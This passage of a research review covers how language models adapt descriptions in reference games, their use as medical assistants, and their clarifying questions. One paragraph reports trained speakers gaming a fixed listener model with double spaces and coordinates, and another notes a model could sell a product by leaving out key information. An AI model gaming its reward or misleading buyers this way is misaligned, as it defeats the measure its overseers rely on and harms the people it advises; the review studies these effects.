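The researchers then tested the speakers with people, using new pictures. Over five rounds with photographs, the speaker trained on the combined objective shortened its messages by 41%, while success rose by 16%. With tangrams, length fell by 29% and success rose by 27%. The speaker trained on success alone was more accurate, but its messages were much longer and did not get shorter. The researchers tested the speaker trained on cost alone with model listeners but not with people. Its accuracy with photographs fell almost to chance.

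By the last round, people also responded faster to the speaker trained on the combined objective than to the one trained on success alone. This benefits listeners, but it may have happened partly because shorter messages take less time to read.

Only the model spoke in these games. People could click on a picture but not ask questions or suggest a better description, so the model never had to adopt a term from its partner. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs observed listeners helping to work out the descriptions, which this experiment did not test. The tangram result also depended on how the program generated text. When it always chose the most likely words, every speaker repeated the same description each time a figure came up, so the researchers added some randomness.

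### Learning brevity from human examples

Models can also learn to shorten their descriptions without being rewarded for success. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) used television scripts, in which characters often mention something at length and refer to it more briefly later. They trained two language models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, to prefer the full form for first mentions and the shorter form for later ones. Without the preference for full first mentions, the models might have started with abbreviations that nobody could understand. The models also learned to produce a special marker before mentioning something again.

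The researchers tested the models on a different task, a reference game without pictures. The speaker had to describe an everyday item, such as a dustpan, without using its name, and GPT-4o-mini had to pick the described item from four options. Over six rounds, Gemma's messages shrank by 26%, from 42 characters to 31, and Llama's by 14%, while accuracy improved. The original models did not become more efficient, and neither did GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People shortened their messages to 17 characters, but this figure excludes the 35.5% of human games in which speakers kept changing their wording. The researchers thought many of these speakers had misunderstood the instructions.

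Hua and colleagues write that their models have no awareness of effort or usefulness and have only learned the patterns in the data better. Training on examples of people being brief produced some of the same behaviour as rewarding success, and so did telling GPT-5.5 to use one or two words. This makes it harder to conclude that ordinary training falls short because it lacks such a reward. Models may already be able to shorten descriptions, and several kinds of training or instruction may get them to do it.

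### Different viewpoints and the listener's gaze

In the games described so far, both players saw the same pictures. *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication* (Tang, Mao and Suhr, 2024) placed the players at different points in a simulated room containing three balls. The speaker saw the target ball in blue, while the listener saw all three in red. A phrase like "the ball on the left" could mislead a listener facing the other way.

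The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, on which ball listeners picked after reading its descriptions. Training on fewer than 200 descriptions raised its success rate with human listeners from 58.9% to as much as 69.3%, compared with 64.9% for GPT-4o and 87.6% for pairs of people. This is a large gain from little data, but the model may have learned to give clearer descriptions in general rather than to take the listener's viewpoint. Researchers could test this by moving the listener while keeping the speaker's view of the balls the same, and checking whether the description changes when it needs to.

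A single reward for success does not identify which words helped. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (September 2026) tried to solve this by training a model to predict where a person would look after hearing each word. One version of their reward gave the speaker credit for each word that moved the predicted gaze closer to the target. Suppose the predicted gaze starts 100 pixels from the target. If "man" brings it to 60 pixels, that word gets (100 − 60)/100 = 0.4. If "pink" then brings it to the target, that word gets 0.6, and any further details get nothing.

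The speaker was Molmo 7B, another open vision-language model. People listened to its descriptions of objects in photographs and clicked on what they thought it meant:

| Speaker | Accuracy | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo before training | 75.2% | 15.4 |
| Reward if the gaze reached the target at any point | 80.0% | 9.5 |
| Reward for each word that moved the gaze closer | 75.5% | 4.0 |
| Reward for success only, with an ordinary listener model | 86.0% | 18.1 |
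| People | 92.5% | 3.4 |

Rewarding success alone again led to higher accuracy and longer messages. Gaze rewards made descriptions shorter, but no version achieved both the highest accuracy and the shortest messages. The gains did not fully carry over when the researchers trained two other models.

Some speakers learned tricks that worked only on machines. One speaker trained with an ordinary listener model put double spaces in 53% of its descriptions, sometimes in the middle of a word. Wright and Suhr suspect that the extra characters gave the listener model more chances to find the target. Another speaker occasionally gave coordinates instead of a description. Because these listeners did not learn during the games, the speakers were exploiting weaknesses in a fixed listener rather than forming private agreements like "Mike has a hat".

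Simpler methods did well when another model, Qwen2.5-VL, was the listener. Adding a length penalty to the success reward cut descriptions from an average of 19.7 words to 9.5 and lowered accuracy only from 61.9% to 61.1%. Training on about 88 human descriptions gave 60.3% accuracy with an average of 3.3 words, a better combination than any of the gaze rewards. Half of the test sets came from the same collection as those descriptions, which probably helped. Even so, the result suggests that a few examples of how people refer to things can replace a lot of trial and error with a simulated listener.

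### When the test becomes the target

Once developers train a model to succeed in reference games, its success becomes weaker evidence of understanding. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable when it is made a target. Suppose 80% of systems that share meanings with people would succeed with short descriptions, but only 5% of other systems would. A system that shares meanings would then be 16 times as likely to succeed as one that doesn't. If training raised the other systems' success rate to 60%, it would be only about 1.3 times as likely.

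Training may also teach a speaker a general recipe, such as dropping a few words whenever an object comes up again. Players cannot memorise a description they have just agreed on, but that does not rule out such a recipe, which would work for new objects even if the speaker did not keep track of what its listener had understood.

But people also learn language under pressure to communicate. Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* that other people's responses regularly let children know whether they have communicated successfully. Few people would take this feedback as a reason to doubt that children understand what they say.

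This is a good reply to the claim that training for success rules out understanding. But it does not make the score a better test, because training could give a model understanding while making success a poor way to detect it. Children also have to communicate with many people for many purposes, whereas these models usually trained with one kind of listener on one kind of game.

The choice of penalty also affects how a model writes. Stöpler and colleagues trained a small speaker model to summarise a passage for a fixed listener model, which then had to answer a question about it. They penalised length to keep the speaker from copying out the whole passage, and the speaker left out small grammatical words, as in a telegram. A penalty based on how unpredictable the text was to the listener model kept the grammar closer to normal. Neither penalty improved the speaker's grammatical ability, so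 the experiment does not yet support the idea that this kind of feedback helps models learn language as children do.

### New partners, objects and tasks

Researchers can make success more informative by testing models on things they did not encounter in training. The studies differ in how far they did this:

| Study | New partners | New objects | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaduguru and colleagues | Yes, people | New pictures of the same kind | No |
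| Hua and colleagues | Yes, GPT-4o-mini | Yes, everyday items | Yes |
| Tang and colleagues | Partly; training also used human listeners | New scenes, possibly in the same rooms | No |
| Wright and Suhr | Yes, people | Photographs similar to those in training | No |

Success with people who took no part in training is good evidence against a private code, but it does not show that the speaker adapts to each person. People go back to longer descriptions when a newcomer replaces the listener. A speaker that had only learned to shorten its descriptions with each repetition would keep using the short versions, even if the experimenter told it about the change, as long as the earlier conversation stayed in its prompt.

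People eventually stop starting afresh with each new partner. Hawkins and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment by Fay and colleagues in which members of eight-person communities took turns communicating through drawings. They started afresh with their first few new partners, but their first drawings for later partners gradually came to resemble those that earlier partners had settled on. The experiment included only four communities, but it suggests also testing whether a model starts to use a short label with strangers after several partners have accepted it.

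Testing a speaker on new kinds of objects would show how general its training was. Vaduguru and colleagues trained separate speakers for photographs and tangrams. If the speaker trained on photographs also adapted when describing tangrams, that would suggest it had learned more than which details to leave out when describing photographs.

A new task could test what happens when a short description fails. Hua and colleagues note that a speaker sometimes needs to go back to more detailed language when a listener is confused, but they leave this for future work. A trained speaker could also switch roles and listen to a person, or help with a puzzle where both players have to correct mistakes. Outside games, developers would need a better definition of success. Vaduguru and colleagues point out that a model could recommend a product in very few words and persuade someone to buy it by leaving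 out important information.

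## Evidence from ordinary use

Outside experiments, people ask language models about rashes, contracts or homework. They mostly use words with settled meanings, and they can say as much as they like. Even then, if models are better at answering questions than at communicating, a model would give the right answer to a complete question, but people who had to write their own questions would often not get that answer.

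### A trial with medical scenarios

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants read a scenario as if it were happening to them, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered.

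Three groups could talk to a model for as long as they wanted. One group had GPT-4o, another had Llama 3, and the third had Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

On their own, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but people using them did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as those of people using the models. For example, if 33% of the people with a model had named a relevant condition, about 46% of the control group would have. The gap between the models alone and the people using them was smaller for choosing a course of action, partly because the models alone were right only 56.3%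 of the time. People using them were right less than 44.2% of the time, and the control group did about as well as they did.

The trial had no group that talked to a doctor by text. In the tangram and basket experiments, pairs of people showed what good communication could achieve on the same task. The trial's control group shows only that people did no better with a model than with a search engine. Some of the shortfall might remain even if a doctor replaced the model.

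### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which makes it possible to see where the answer disappeared:

| Model | Named by the model alone | Mentioned in the conversation | Named by the person afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

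On average, the success rate fell by about 26 percentage points before the model mentioned a relevant condition, and by at least 34 points afterwards. More than 65% of people failed to name a relevant condition, but the model failed to mention one in only about 31% of conversations. At least half of the people who failed therefore had a relevant condition on their screen.

The earlier loss was at least partly due to what people left out. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of these, the person added more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never mentioned where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In another scenario, two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that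 person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The researchers present this as an example of inconsistent advice, but GPT-4o also could have asked how the headache began.

The later loss is harder to interpret. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. People listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better than someone picking from the models' suggestions at random. But a person can understand two suggestions perfectly and still not know which is right, because choosing between them takes medical knowledge. The scoring also favoured longer lists, because one relevant condition was enough for an answer to count as correct, and the models may have listed more conditions when answering alone than people did.

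Patients' lack of medical knowledge does not fully excuse the models, because doctors' patients lack it too. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors reached after reading the referral letter and asking about the patient's history was the one they eventually accepted. The patients did not have to know which symptoms mattered, because it was the doctors' job to find out.

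Nobody seems to have repeated the trial with newer models and members of the public. Tests without real users suggest that newer models still make mistakes, but the test format affects how many. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on how urgently patients needed care. Their average accuracy was 63.6% when they had to choose a lettered option and 70.1% when they could reply freely to a natural message. But the researchers supplied the messages, so this comparison does not account for details that real patients would leave out.

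Simulated patients are also a poor substitute for people. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but its success on a scenario was unrelated to people's success on it. A model playing a patient may describe symptoms in a way that another model can easily use. Similarly, two copies of GPT-5 did better with tangrams than a person paired with GPT-5.

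### Benchmark questions as conversations

Medical advice is a demanding case because the person has to describe symptoms and then judge the answer. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) studied simpler exchanges. They took 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used benchmark of school and university subjects, and had people answer them with help from GPT-4o or a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b. Participants could ask the model anything but could not copy and paste the question. They earned ten cents for each correct answer.

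The researchers also gave each model the full question 50 times and let it answer at length. The table compares these results with those of people who could use the model straight away:

| Subject | GPT-4o alone | Person with GPT-4o | Llama alone | Person with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 99% | 92% | 88% | 86% |
| High school mathematics | 85% | 70% | 64% | 62% |
| College mathematics | 73% | 52% | 41% | 46% |
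| Physics | 97% | 84% | 62% | 67% |
| Moral scenarios | 72% | 79% | 49% | 72% |

A model's benchmark score poorly predicted how accurate people were when they used it. Across questions, the correlation between the two was only 0.45. If people with a model had been as accurate as the model alone on every question, Chang and colleagues would have expected a correlation of at least 0.88, even with few answers per question. The average gap between the two models also shrank from 25 percentage points to 9 when people used them.

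In mathematics and physics, people using GPT-4o scored 7 to 21 points lower than GPT-4o alone, while people using Llama scored almost as well as Llama alone. Llama made more mistakes, and people caught some of them. Scoring close to or above the model alone doesn't always mean that the person and the model worked well together. On the moral scenarios, people using Llama scored far higher than Llama alone, but people in the same group scored 79% without any model, so they probably contributed most of the right answers themselves.

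To find out where errors came from, Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o always answered correctly alone but that people got wrong with its help. In more than 300 such conversations, GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36%, a wrong answer in 21%, and no clear answer in 43%. In most cases, the person had not started with a close rewording of the question, and many had asked a related question that left out something important.

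A larger share of the loss therefore happened before the model answered than in the medical trial, where at least half of those who failed had seen a relevant condition. This makes sense because a number that matches option C is easier to recognise than the right diagnosis among several. The ban on copying may also have increased the loss before the model answered. People with a written question would normally paste it in, though they often have only a rough question in mind.

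Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed these conversations to separate people's ability to answer questions alone from their ability to do so with a model. The two abilities were distinct but correlated, at about 0.64 in the most precise estimate. People whose messages showed more awareness of what the model knew did better with it, but no better alone. The model's answers also improved when a person showed more of this awareness than usual. Riedl and Weidmann suggest that people were adapting to the model but it was not adapting to them. This fits the games, in which people often moved towards the model's way of describing things.

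Their finding that people with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone is less well supported. The 71% they give for GPT-4o alone matches its score when it had to reply with a single letter. When it could write freely, it scored about 87% across all the questions, while people using it scored about 78%.

### Clarification and repair in conversation logs

Both experiments gave people a task. Logs of ordinary conversations contain people's own requests, but usually no correct answer, so researchers have to look for signs that the two sides did or did not understand each other. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) looked for these signs in two collections of conversations with OpenAI models, WildChat and Bing Chat, and compared them with MultiWOZ, in which a person plays the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled the turns, and its labels agreed reasonably well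 with the researchers' labels on a small sample.

| Act | Example | With a model | With a human assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Asking whether someone wants a story or a plan for one | Users 6%, models 2% | Users 3%, assistants 2% |
| Follow-up | Asking for a longer version of a story | Users 15.6 times as often as models | Users 1.7 times as often as assistants |
| Repair | Saying that one meant JavaScript, not Python | Users 18% | Users 3% |
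| Reformulation | Making the same request in other words | Users 5% | Users 4% |
| Over-response | Adding a plan to the story someone asked for | Models 45% | Assistants 5% |

The percentages are shares of each side's turns. The paper may have swapped the repair and reformulation rates for conversations with a model, because it also says the repair rate is lower than 10.7%, the share of sessions in which a returning WildChat user repaired or reworded a request from the previous half hour. Either way, users had to correct or repeat themselves much more often with a model than with a human assistant.

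Shaikh and colleagues conclude that models clarify a third as often as people, but they compare models with the models' own users, who have a different role. Human assistants also clarified in only 2% of their turns. The difference in follow-ups is better evidence that models leave more of the work to users, though the requests in the three collections differed.

Early signs of failure, such as a repair or reformulation, also predicted later ones. In WildChat, 12% of first turns contained such a sign, compared with 30% of turns that came right after a turn with one. In Bing Chat, the figures were 8% and 32%. The researchers describe the failures as compounding, but some requests may simply be harder than others. Suppose a fifth of requests have a 40% chance of failure on every turn and the rest have a 5% chance. Failures would then occur in 12% of turns overall and in 28% of turns that followed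 another failure, even if no failure caused the next.

An earlier study, *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023), compared GPT-3.5 with people who were giving emotional support, teaching English or asking for donations. For each turn these people took, GPT-3.5 wrote its own from the same conversation so far. In the emotional support conversations, people asked follow-up questions in 28% of turns and clarifying questions in 3%. GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 11% and no clarifying questions. As a teacher, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions about as often as people did, but clarifying questions much less often.

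The two studies seem to disagree about acknowledgement (showing that one has understood), at least partly because they define it differently. In the emotional support conversations, GPT-3.5 acknowledged in 1% of turns and people in 13%. In the logs, models acknowledged too much. The earlier study counted only turns that did nothing else, such as "I see", while the later one also counted repeating the request before answering it. Repeating a request is weak evidence of having understood it, as the long confirmations in the basket game showed.

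The 2023 study also supports the suspicion that training on people's preferences discourages conversational grounding. The more of this training the researchers gave the open model Mistral 7B, the less it agreed with people about when to clarify, follow up or acknowledge. In the preference data, 13.8% of preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. That data came from AI ratings, but the researchers found similar declines in models trained on human feedback.

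### Getting models to ask more

Telling models to ask questions does not ensure that they ask at the right time. With such an instruction, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42% of its emotional support turns, compared with 28% for people. It also asked clarifying questions more often than it had without the instruction, but not at the points where people had asked them.

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues had more success telling a model to ask questions selectively. They built a test from 1,740 real requests, only some of which called for a question. The models they tried, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost never asked when they should have and averaged 23%, worse than the 33% expected from choosing at random. The researchers then trained a program to predict from a request whether the user was likely to run into trouble, and told Llama 3.1 8B to ask a question only when the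 program predicted trouble. Its score rose to 54%. However, the test measures only whether a model asks a question, not whether the question is useful.

Training can improve the clarifying questions that models ask. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), models had to recover details that simulated users had left out of their requests. When the models could decide how much to ask, training raised their scores by about 45 to 58 points, depending on the model and on how patient the user was. The trained models still stopped asking too soon.

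People seem to like it when an AI agent asks them for more context. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, adapted Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to do this for health problems. In a blinded comparison, 130 people discussed their own health questions with both versions and rated the adapted one as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to them. The ratings may also reflect the layout, since the adapted version kept its best answer so far in a separate column. More importantly, the researchers measured what people thought of the conversations, not whether they came away with the right answer.

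Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, found that these do not always occur together. They had 180 people make everyday decisions with an AI assistant, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. Everyone received one correct answer and two that broke a stated requirement. For example, an answer could match the person's preference about installation but miss the deadline.

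People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. Yet the assistant had assembled its answers from prewritten paragraphs based on the options people chose, without working out what anyone meant. The exchange did establish a preference, but people seem to have taken it as evidence that the assistant understood more than that. They were most likely to accept an error when it concerned the same part of the decision as one of the questions.
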